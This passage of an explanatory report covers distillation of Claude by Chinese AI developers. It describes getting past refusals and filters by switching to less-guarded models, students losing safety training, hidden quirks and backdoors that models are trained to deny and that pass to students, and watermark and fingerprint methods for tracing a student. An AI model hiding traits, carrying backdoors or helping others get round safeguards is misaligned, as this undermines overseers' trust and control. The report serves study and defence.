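The researchers also tried a version of Claude behind filters built to stop help with chemical weapons. The filters blocked 99.92% of the original harmless questions, which would make the service useless to an honest chemist. A different set of harmless questions got through, and a student trained on the answers recovered 49.0%, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on an unfiltered Claude model.

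Providers don't try to block every request that could have a dangerous use. In its September report, Anthropic describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or poisons. Its biology filter let most of this through by design, because it is meant to keep known weapons away from novices. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biology abilities is to vet users. A distiller who gets past the account checks can therefore collect a good deal of material on advanced biology without being refused.

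A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have tried to remove such knowledge altogether, which they call unlearning, but the usual methods tend only to suppress it, and a little further training can bring it back. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that the suppressed abilities did not carry over when they distilled such a model into a fresh student. Since a student doesn't learn from its teacher what the teacher can't do, providers have a reason to remove knowledge from their models rather than only train them to refuse. The finding offers little reassurance about Claude, which could do the chemistry tasks once the researchers had bypassed its refusals. Qwen and Kimi are also not fresh students, since each brings whatever it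 learned in its own initial training.

### Zhipu and the hacking exercises

The clearest reported attempt to distil a dangerous ability directly is Zhipu's. Anthropic says that before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, its researchers used public collections of software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a system to find a planted secret. The researchers then needed a strong model to solve the challenges.

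Zhipu's researchers first tried Claude Fable, which has stronger cyber safeguards than Anthropic's other public models. Anthropic says these safeguards spoiled the results until the researchers gave up. They then switched to the best model of another American company, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

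Refusals did make a difference here, at least for Fable. But however strict one company is, a distiller can still use the least guarded model that is good enough for the job. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in saying that its best model refused and a competitor's complied, and the competitor's account isn't public.

The case is good evidence of what Zhipu wanted, but it doesn't show how much GLM 5.3 gained. Defenders also train on capture-the-flag exercises, so Zhipu's purpose may have been defensive. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, is far behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, and open-weight models as a group lag further in this area than they do overall. The gap would probably be smaller if Chinese developers were easily absorbing hacking skills from American models, though K3 might have been even further behind without those models.

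OpenAI also treats distillation as a safety problem and singles out exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety. O'Shei reports that the company worries distillation will transfer abilities that also help attackers. The worry is reasonable, since finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. But OpenAI trained its student models on coding and defensive work, so their gains don't measure offensive skill.

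### Where the safeguards are

Some of Claude's safeguards are in the model and others are in the service around it, so whether a safeguard could pass to a student model depends on which kind it is.

| Safeguard | Where it is | What a customer sees | In a student that someone has downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | A refusal, in words | Present if the developer trained it in |
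| Filters on questions and answers | Separate programs on the provider's servers | A blocked request | Absent unless the user adds them |
| Monitoring for suspicious patterns | The provider's records of many requests | Nothing | Absent, because the provider has no records |
| Identity checks and bans | The provider's customer accounts | A demand for identification, or a closed account | Absent, because there are no accounts |

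Of a closed model's safeguards, only refusal training produces text that a student model could imitate. A filter might block an answer, but collecting answers does not copy the filter, no matter how many are collected. Monitoring compares each request with thousands of others, so it doesn't work when someone runs a model on a private machine and sends no requests to anyone.

Even refusals are unlikely to end up in the training data. A developer who wants worked solutions has good reason to discard refusals, much as DeepSeek discarded wrong answers when it built the training set for the models distilled from R1.

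The developer that releases a model can build its own safeguards. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about the level of GPT-4o, and better with the company's risk control system around it. A business that downloads R1 can add a similar system, but an attacker won't.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, have a name for the general problem, the capability–governance asymmetry. They write $\mathcal{K}(M)$ for what a model $M$ can usefully do and $\mathcal{G}(M)$ for the properties that keep it under control, such as consistent refusals. Their concern is a student $S$ and teacher $T$ for which

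$$\Delta(\mathcal{K}(S), \mathcal{K}(T)) \text{ is small, but } \Delta(\mathcal{G}(S), \mathcal{G}(T)) \text{ is not,}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two models. Distillation pushes the student toward the teacher's answers, and nothing in the procedure pushes it toward the teacher's restraint. They would like developers to build models that can't perform well unless certain internal constraints hold, so that anyone who copied the performance would have to copy the constraints too.

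Wei and Shu's argument is purely conceptual. They report no experiment and leave out the details someone else would need to build such a model. Monitoring and account checks stay behind almost by definition, because they aren't properties of a model. Whether refusals also stay behind is a factual question that other researchers have tested.

### What happens to the student's own refusals

Most student models have some refusal training before distillation begins. If a developer then fine-tunes the student only on harmless questions, the loss doesn't penalise it for changing how it responds to harmful requests. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training that improves the harmless answers can accidentally weaken the refusals.

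Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, showed that distillation can leave safeguards behind, at a cost of about $12. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, a small medical model, and trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 of the harmless answers. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to Meditron, the newly trained Llama and the original Llama. An automated check judged the newly trained Llama's response unsafe on 43 of the 50 requests, Meditron's on 33 and the original Llama's on 23.

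Comparing the two copies of Llama is more informative than comparing the student with its teacher. The student lost restraint it already had, although its training included no harmful answers. The paper describes the student as having copied its teacher's skill but not its safeguards. However, the teacher fails on two thirds of harmful requests, so it had few safeguards to pass on and is a poor stand-in for Claude.

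*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same effect in several families of models. Distillation on harmless tasks made the students more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question in training, worsened this loss of safety. The experiments covered only general instruction-following and trained a small set of added weights, not the whole model. The developers Anthropic accuses were collecting mostly code and reasoning, so the result may not fully apply to their models.

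Deliberately copying a teacher's caution can also make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to resist jailbreaks became easier to jailbreak, even though only 3.1% of attempts succeeded against o1-mini itself. The researchers suspect that the students magnified the teacher's small weaknesses, and that training on so many borderline examples also did harm.

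Other results are more mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares students of reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models on several measures of trustworthiness. Under one kind of attack, the students leaked private information about half as often (49.7% against 96.5%). But they produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts, and they refused 32% of harmless moral questions, which the ordinary models almost never refused.

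In *DART* (2026), which concerns questions about demographic groups, a student model learned its teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers inoffensive. After the researchers added a stage of auditing and repair, the final model was more accurate and less toxic than the one they had started with.

So a student tends to lose refusals when its developer ignores them, but a developer who pays attention can restore at least some. Some papers, such as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026), make the stronger claim that distilled models often lose their teacher's safety training. That paper cites only two others for the claim, and one is Jahan and Sun's test with 50 prompts. These experiments mostly used small students and stopped soon after distillation. Alibaba and Moonshot train large models through many further stages, and how they handle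 refusals in those stages probably matters more than the earlier effect of training on Claude's answers.

### Traits that cross unseen

A student model might still pick up refusals by a less obvious route. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up its teacher's habits from unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher that prefers owls can come to prefer owls too.

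It works best when teacher and student start from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both start at $\theta_0$ and further training has moved the teacher by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training questions respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta\theta$. With squared error as the loss, the student's first training step is proportional to $J^{\top}J\Delta\theta$, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

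$$\Delta\theta^{\top} J^{\top} J\, \Delta\theta = \lVert J\Delta\theta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

If the student has the same starting weights as the teacher, distillation moves it in the direction the teacher's weights changed, or at worst sideways, whatever the questions are about. The student may also pick up other effects of that change. There is no such guarantee if the starting weights differ.

Prasanna and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits also transfer. As teachers, they used 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which other researchers had trained to have a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to deny it. For each teacher, they trained a student, a copy of the original Llama, on the teacher's answers to ordinary chat questions. When asked directly, the teachers admitted their quirks 22% of the time on average, and the students 65% at the point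 in training when they admitted them most often. Removing every answer that displayed the quirk made no significant difference, so the quirk was transferred by answers that didn't visibly display it.

The figure was only 18% when the student was a smaller Llama, which doesn't share the teacher's starting weights. The Chinese cases are much closer to this one, since Claude is the teacher and the student comes from a different model family. Claude's refusals come from training, as the quirks do, so its ordinary answers could in principle pass the refusals on to a student, but the effect on Qwen or Kimi is probably small.

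*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) tested distillation in the opposite direction, from a Chinese model to American ones, and also found that useful skill passed to the students while refusals did not. The researchers trained American models on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 45 points more censored on questions sensitive for China than on matched control questions. The students got better at finance and stayed as uncensored as the American model they came from. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that offers such models, so they have a commercial interest in this result.

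Simple traits can cross between families. In a second experiment, Prasanna and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher a favourite animal and trained a Llama student on its chat answers and mathematics solutions, after removing every answer that hinted at the animal. The student got better at mathematics and named the animal as its favourite 34% of the time. They then looked for ways to keep the mathematics and lose the animal:

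| Change to the training | Mathematics accuracy | Names the teacher's animal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 34% |
| Reword the questions | 78% | 22% |
| Reword the answers in sections | 73% | 11% |
| Reword each answer in one pass | 53% | 5% |
| Repeat 1,000 examples 16 times instead of using 16,000 once | About the same as with no change | 2% |

This is good news for the researchers, who want to take useful skills from a model they don't trust without its bad habits. The same separation would let a developer copy a closed model's skills without its restraint. An animal preference is a very simple stand-in for bad habits or restraint, though, and the researchers don't know why repetition works. The preference also transferred mainly through the chat answers, and the mathematics solutions alone transferred little of it. A developer who collects mainly code and mathematics for distillation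 may therefore pick up fewer of the teacher's habits without trying to avoid them.

According to Prasanna and colleagues, Draganov and others found in 2026 that even backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, can pass between model families and survive attempts to filter them out. Inspecting the training text therefore does not reliably show what a student model has picked up.

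### Refusals in a published model

In October Anthropic made the broader complaint that models built by distillation have come out without safeguards in proportion to their abilities, and it gave Zhipu as an example. Zhipu's campaign shows which skills the company wanted, but not how GLM 5.3 responds to a request for help with an attack.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. This doesn't show that distillation removed the safeguards, because DeepSeek may have put less work into refusals than its American competitors did. The result is also more than a year old and isn't direct evidence about K3.1 Pro or the latest Qwen models.

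Even if DeepSeek had matched the American models exactly, anyone with the weights could still have removed the refusals. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work which found that a model represents refusal as a single direction in its internal activity, so a person with access to the weights can weaken it without retraining the model. Kaunismaa and colleagues downloaded models from Hugging Face whose refusals had already been removed, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which are not alleged to be covert copies of Claude.

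Safeguards are weak in any open-weight model, and distillation is not the main reason. But distillation can make a model more capable. A state that wants to know whether its firms' models have made the world more dangerous would therefore learn less from the student model's refusal rate than from how much the student can help an attacker once its refusals are removed, compared with other open models whose refusals have also been removed.

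Such a test would also go out of date as better teacher models appear. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' work, the same published Llama model recovered 38.8% of the gap with one Claude model as its teacher and 71.1% with a later one. They suggest that developers of open models check for dangerous gains before release and allow for better teachers in the future.

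## Whether a released model can be traced to its teacher

Enforcing a rule about distilled models requires proof that a particular model learned from another, whereas anyone can test a published model for dangerous abilities without knowing how its developer trained it. The evidence can come from the teacher model's provider, which keeps records of who used the model, or from the student model. The accusations of 2026 rest mostly on providers' records.

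### What a provider's records can show

A provider can see which accounts share a payment method, connect from the same addresses or send their requests in sync. These patterns show that one operator runs many accounts, but the operator is often a reseller with unrelated customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, some aggregators automatically disguise the metadata that would help a provider identify the user.

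In February Anthropic described how it linked accounts to companies. It used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched the metadata on Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax it relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A link to a named employee is much better evidence than timing, since a burst of traffic before a product launch could be a coincidence.

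All of this is evidence that a company collected answers, but not that it trained on them. It might have used them to write software, to compare Claude with its own model, or to serve its customers. Some requests come much closer to being evidence of training. Anthropic says, for example, that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. But a provider's logs still don't show which data went into the model that the developer released.

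Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in its attributions in February and September, without saying what probability it meant. The September report covers more companies and gives far more detail on how they extracted Claude's reasoning, but less on how Anthropic identified them. It doesn't go through the evidence company by company, unlike the February announcement, which did so briefly. For a network of fake dating apps, it lists web domains and a server address that other investigators can look up, but it lists nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, so some outsiders may have checked the attributions, but the public can't.

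A company that has the records may still be unable to tell quickly whether a new model was distilled from its own. On 22 July, while officials were accusing Moonshot, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### A model that gives the wrong name

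The evidence that spreads fastest online is a model identifying itself as another company's product. Users noticed in January that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, researchers from the MATS training programme asked Kimi K3 on 17 July what it was, with no other instructions, and it answered Claude four times out of ten. Three days later it answered Kimi every time, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

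The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that when he wrote the beginning of K3's reply himself, K3 completed it with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models never give these names when describing themselves, so K3 is unlikely to have learned them from Claude's answers about itself. Programmers use the names in software that calls Claude, and K3 could have learned them from stored transcripts or public code.

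The name a model gives itself is weak evidence of whether it was trained on another model's outputs. DeepSeek's V3 called itself ChatGPT, but it could have learned to do so from the many web pages in which AI systems introduce themselves. A developer that wants to hide its teacher can also replace the teacher's name in the data before training. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 called itself GLM in all ten of the MATS researchers' runs, although Anthropic accuses Zhipu of training GLM models on Claude's reasoning.

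Style is harder to clean up than a name, but it doesn't point to one teacher. The MATS researchers counted a few verbal habits in the models' responses to their honesty tests:

| Share of responses containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase like "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| "Genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% |
| An em dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% |

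K3's punctuation resembles GPT-5.2's, and it rarely uses a preface common in Claude's writing. Greenblatt found that K3's statements about its values resemble Claude's, but that its hidden reasoning reads more like OpenAI's. This mix would fit a model trained on several teachers, or one trained on web data full of output from all of them. The researchers picked the phrases by hand, call the comparison exploratory, and conclude that K3's behaviour does not prove distillation.

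Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared phrases if they are rare enough, though models that learned from the same web pages will share some rare mistakes too. Getting the student to recite its training examples would be more direct. Barbero and colleagues did this with the open model OLMo 2 by giving it only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it continue. They generated a million samples and compared them by meaning with OLMo's published training data. They estimate that matching the text letter by letter would have missed at least nine tenths of the copied examples. A provider that had kept the answers it sold to suspicious accounts could run the same search on a released student. It would also need to test models that weren't trained on its answers, because models often write similar solutions to the same problem.

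### Fingerprints

Several research groups have looked for fingerprints, which are measurable patterns in a model or its outputs that survive further training. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares how two models distribute attention across a text. Distillation barely changed the fingerprints, with similarity scores of at least 0.987, where 1 is a perfect match. But the method matched each student to the model it was built from, not to its teacher. It would link DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model to Alibaba's Qwen, but wouldn't show that the reasoning came from its teacher, R1. The method can therefore help identify a developer that relabels somebody else's open model, but not one that designed its own model and trained it on Claude's answers.

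*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) describes a method for identifying a model's teacher. Large models often consist of many expert sub-networks, and the way a model divides work among them leaves a pattern. The researchers had no access to the internals of the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, or its suspected students, so they trained a stand-in model on the text of each and compared the stand-ins. They separated distilled from undistilled students with 100% accuracy. However, all the students were versions of one small model, which makes the task far easier than detecting Claude's influence on K3 when there are a dozen possible teachers. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a method that needs only the student's weights, not the teacher's weights or the training data, so it suits a published model.

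None of these methods requires the provider to prepare anything in advance, which is convenient but leaves the tester to guess how a model that wasn't distilled from the teacher would have scored. A watermark removes much of that guesswork.

### Counting green tokens

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's answers and that only someone with a secret key can detect. Readers don't notice it. The best-known scheme, which John Kirchenbauer and others proposed in 2023, works like this when the aim is to catch a student:

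1. Before the teacher picks each token, its software combines the secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to mark a random part of the vocabulary as green. The green part changes from position to position.
2. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the teacher picks them more often than chance would predict.
3. A developer trains a student on the answers, and the student picks up a faint version of the same preference.
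4. The tester has the student write some text, uses the key to work out which tokens were green at each position, and counts them.

If green tokens make up a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, a student that never saw marked text should produce about $\gamma n$ of them in $n$ tokens. The tester compares this with the actual count $g$:

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance deviation. With 10,000 tokens and half the vocabulary green, the tester expects 5,000 green tokens, give or take 50. A count of 5,150 gives $z = 150/50 = 3$. A model that wasn't trained on the teacher's output would score that high about once in 740 tests. More text makes the same small preference easier to detect. If 51.5% of the student's tokens are still green over 40,000 tokens, $z$ rises to 6, and the chance of a false alarm falls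 to about one in a billion.

A false-alarm chance of one in 740 per test is too high when investigators run many tests. If they test 100 innocent models against one key and treat $z = 3$ as proof, they have about a 13% chance of accusing at least one of them. With ten keys per model, they run 1,000 tests, and the chance rises to 74%. To keep the total risk at 1%, they would need a false-alarm chance of one in 100,000 per test, or a $z$ of about 4.3. The provider also has to fix its key in advance, since anyone who can try thousands of keys on a finished student will find one that fits.

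The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of repetitive text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) ran the test on models that had not been trained on marked text. When they prompted a model with marked text and didn't exclude repeated or copied phrases, the average calculated false-alarm probability was below one in $10^{30}$, which would wrongly indicate that the model had almost certainly been trained on marked text. Excluding these phrases fixed the problem.

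Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a more cautious formula. If $\hat g$ is the green share of the student's tokens, the false-alarm probability is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(\hat g-\gamma)^2}$$

For the example with 5,150 green tokens, this gives about 1.1%, eight times the ordinary figure. A court might prefer the higher figure because it is a guaranteed upper limit.

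The test doesn't suit some watermarks. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that if the scheme doesn't apply its bias token by token, a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs can still score well above chance. That model may tend to use the same words as the teacher.

### How much of the mark reaches a student

Sander and colleagues call a watermark radioactive if it leaves a trace in models trained on the marked text. They had one Llama model write 100,000 marked questions and answers, about 14 million tokens, and trained an older Llama, the student, on various mixtures of marked and unmarked text. With the student's weights, they could detect the mark at a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000 when only 5% of the fine-tuning data carried it, even without knowing which answers the student had seen. When they could only read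 the student's output, about 10% of the data had to be marked. If the provider had kept every answer it sold to the developer, 1% was enough with or without the weights.

Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to trace the model to a teacher that watermarks its text. A tester with the weights can feed the teacher's watermarked text into the student and check which token it predicts next. This reveals the watermark's preference for certain tokens better than looking for that preference in new text the student generates.

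Detection depends heavily on the window, the number of previous tokens that determine the green list. In one comparison, the average false-alarm probability was around $10^{-44}$ with a window of one token and $10^{-10}$ with two, but about 4% with four, which is weak evidence. Further training also makes the watermark harder to detect. A second round of fine-tuning on text written by people raised the average from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which would still satisfy most testers.

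Xu and colleagues tried to design a mark that students would learn more readily. Their software uses a stand-in student to predict which green tokens would have the most effect in training, and favours those. At the same accuracy on school mathematics problems, this reduced the false-alarm probability from 0.09 to 0.01, still far above the one in 100,000 that large-scale testing would need.

In the largest test so far, described in *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained 1,200 student models of 24 kinds on watermarked mathematical reasoning and tried to identify them from their output alone. They calculated how training on a student's text would change the weights of a small separate model, rather than counting tokens. They did the same with text the teacher had written under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that text from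 any ordinary model would produce, they checked whether the changes from the student's text were closest to those from the real key's text.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this method caught 79% of the students with a window of one token and 45% with a window of three. The older counting test caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The new method's false-alarm probability can't go below one in 1,000 because there are only 1,000 keys to rank. Reaching one in 100,000 would take 99,999 decoys, and the provider would have to generate fresh text under every one.

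The test conditions also favored detection, because every training example carried the mark. With the three-token window, detection was no better than chance when 10% or fewer of the examples were marked, and it passed 90% only once three quarters were. Students trained on mathematics were almost undetectable when the testers asked them for code or ordinary chat. Reinforcement learning hardly affected detection, but another round of fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text reduced it to chance. The older method, which used the student's weights and the original training answers, still detected 82% of those fine-tuned students at a 1% false-alarm rate.

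Differences in method may explain why Chang and colleagues and Sander and colleagues seem to disagree about whether a model can be traced when 10% of its training data is watermarked. Sander and colleagues trained on far more text and used a watermark that visibly shifts the teacher's word choices, while Chang and colleagues used one that changes them less, as commercial providers do. If a developer mixes Claude's answers with plenty of other data and then trains its model for several more stages, a test based only on the model's output would probably not detect the distillation.

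### The watermarks Bessent described

On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. MeriTalk reports that he also raised the possibility of sanctions. *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft* points out that he didn't identify any companies or give technical evidence.

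If Bessent meant this literally, he was describing the kind of result that Sander and colleagues obtained in the laboratory. The dates make this hard to believe for Claude, the model at the centre of the dispute over K3. Anthropic announced its text watermark on 14 August, more than three weeks after Bessent spoke. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that "future" models will carry it and that older ones will follow over the coming months. Answers that Moonshot or Alibaba collected in the spring and early summer would not contain this watermark, so nobody can use it to show that K3 or Qwen 3.7 were trained on them.

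Google could also have tested Chinese models for the watermark it put on some of Gemini's answers for a study published in 2024. Or a company might have used a watermark it never disclosed. Bessent may also have used "watermarks" loosely for signs like K3 calling itself Claude, which people were sharing that same week. Readers can't weigh the statement as evidence unless officials publish details of any statistical result behind it. Officials could say which models and keys they tested, and give the false-alarm rate, without revealing the keys themselves.

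Future models will be easier to test. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists nearly all current Claude models as watermarked, including the older Opus 4.6 to 4.8. Anthropic also lets approved regulators, police and independent researchers apply to use its detector. The detector checks text, so testing a student model would still need the methods above.

Claude's watermark is also sparser in code and factual answers, because it works only where several words would do equally well, and distillers have mostly wanted code. On Opus 4.6, which Alibaba targeted, and several other older models, the watermark may not work reliably if the customer changes the temperature or similar settings. A distiller could deliberately choose Opus 4.6 and those settings.

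### Innocent ways to pick up a trace

If a tester finds a strong Claude watermark in a Chinese model and has done the statistics correctly, the result shows that Claude's text was in the training data, but the text could have got there in several ways.

People post AI answers online all the time, and Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide. A developer that trains on next year's web will therefore train on marked text even if it doesn't intend to, as DeepSeek says happened with OpenAI's answers. A test that usually misses students whose data was only a tenth Claude's is unlikely to be triggered by a few stray web pages. Accidental exposure matters more for the test on published weights, which is more sensitive. Testers should therefore also run it on models trained at about the same time by developers nobody suspects. If those models test positive too, a positive result for the accused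 model is weak evidence against its developer.

The developer may also have bought the text. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or organisation, so answers from a fake account look the same as answers SenseTime bought from a data vendor, or answers a paying customer obtained within the rules and later published. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that their test can show that a developer trained on a model's output, but not that the developer used the model itself.

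A teacher is harder to trace when models are distilled in a chain. If one company trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes it under an open licence, a second company can lawfully distil that model and end up with some of Claude's traits. Barbero and colleagues found that models repeat their training examples, which suggests that whole passages could be passed on this way. The teacher in the Meta experiment's main tests was itself a student, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The watermark correctly identified that teacher, whereas a test based on names or style might have pointed to R1 or to Qwen.

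### What each kind of evidence could support

| Evidence | What it could justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's account records | Banning accounts; penalties for fraud, if an independent body has checked the records | Whether the developer trained on the answers |
| A wrong name or a familiar style | Opening an investigation | Almost everything else |
| A fingerprint that matches a base model | A finding that one model was built from another | Who the teacher was |
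| Recited examples that match the provider's logs | A finding that training on those answers is likely | How the developer got them |
| A watermark found at one in 100,000 or better, with the key fixed in advance and unsuspected models as a comparison | A finding that the provider's text was in the training data | Who collected the text, and whether they broke any rule |

Account records and a watermark complement each other because the records can show deception and the watermark can show training. But the two may concern different text. For example, a company could collect a model's answers through fake accounts, discard them, and train on watermarked text from the web.

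A provider could link a released model to the accounts it suspects by watermarking their answers with a separate key. If the model then tested positive for that key, ordinary web text and other customers' answers would no longer explain the result, though resold transcripts still might. If each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February count had its own key, a model trained on none of their answers would still produce about 32 false alarms at $z = 3$, and each key would mark too little text to leave much of a trace. Using one key for each suspected campaign would avoid both problems, provided the company identified the campaign while it was still running.

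## Whether providers can stop distillation of their models

A provider that detects a distillation campaign while it is underway can try to stop it as well as gather evidence. It can close the accounts, hide the part of each answer most useful for training, or change the answers so that a student model learns less from them. All of these measures can also hurt honest customers, because those customers often ask for the same things as distillers.

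### How the answers leave

The most direct way to get a closed model's outputs is through an account with the provider, either a subscription or API access. Cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to closed models, including Claude. Unofficial proxies, such as the "transfer stations" described by the US agencies, resell access to customers the provider would have turned away. Some data vendors sell transcripts of other people's conversations with a model.

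These routes differ in how much the provider knows about the customer. The provider can check the name and payment card behind a direct account. On a cloud platform, another company signs up the customer. When customers go through a proxy, the provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the reseller's customers. A developer that buys transcripts never contacts the provider. Anthropic says SenseTime got some of Claude's answers this way.

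### Checking accounts and looking for patterns

In February Anthropic said it had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often used these to set up fraudulent accounts. Legitimate students, security researchers and start-ups must therefore pass stricter checks before they can start work.

Per-account usage limits do little on their own. The accounts in Anthropic's February count averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, and Moonshot relayed fewer than six requests per account per day for its own users. A limit low enough to stop that would also block many paying customers.

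Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request would seem ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts would be suspicious. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for usage out of proportion to a subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A legitimate start-up could show all of these signs if its app became popular on its first day.

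Some developers also authorise distillation to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026). An authorised customer's traffic may look just like a covert distiller's, so the provider has to know who is sending the queries as well as what they contain.

Anthropic uses a classifier, a model that sorts requests into acceptable and suspect ones, to detect attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. It reportedly works in two stages, covers Anthropic's main commercial models, and has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. That is close to the rate for the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. If the figure refers to individual requests, the classifier would wrongly flag fewer than 1,000 in every million legitimate ones. Those errors would probably fall more often on users whose requests resemble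 distillation, such as a teacher who wants the full working for hundreds of problems.

Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning get stricter usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but customers whose legitimate requests are blocked by mistake also have to pay.

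### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. In Anthropic's experiment, this lowered the student's score from 80.4% to 71.8%. But users can then no longer check every step that led to an answer.

Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic sends that reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted "thinking block", and the software returns the block with each new message. This block is the coded reference that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly got Claude to turn back into readable text.

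In response, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If the customer has changed any of them, the API returns an error. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without the reasoning in them.

On Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Claude can read an encrypted reasoning block only if it is submitted from the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic introduced this restriction partly for privacy, since reasoning can contain personal information. It also makes stolen or purchased transcripts less useful, because a buyer still gets the answers but can't use a new account to have Claude read out the encrypted reasoning. Of the defences Anthropic has described, this one comes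 closest to addressing the trade in transcripts, which account checks don't cover.

Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones, according to 许. Without that restriction, someone could use a company's weakest model to undo the protection on its best one.

Many honest developers edit earlier parts of a conversation too. They shorten the history when it gets too long, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through a task, so their software may now need rewriting. Dropping the thinking blocks avoids the error but can use many more tokens, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't need to do anything. Developers who leave the history alone may save money because the API can reuse more of its stored work.

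Anthropic began with new customers to avoid breaking its existing customers' software. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, the group in which the company sees the most distillation. It applies to everyone only on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic accepted weaker protection for several current models as a result, and other providers will face the same choice.

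### Answers that teach less

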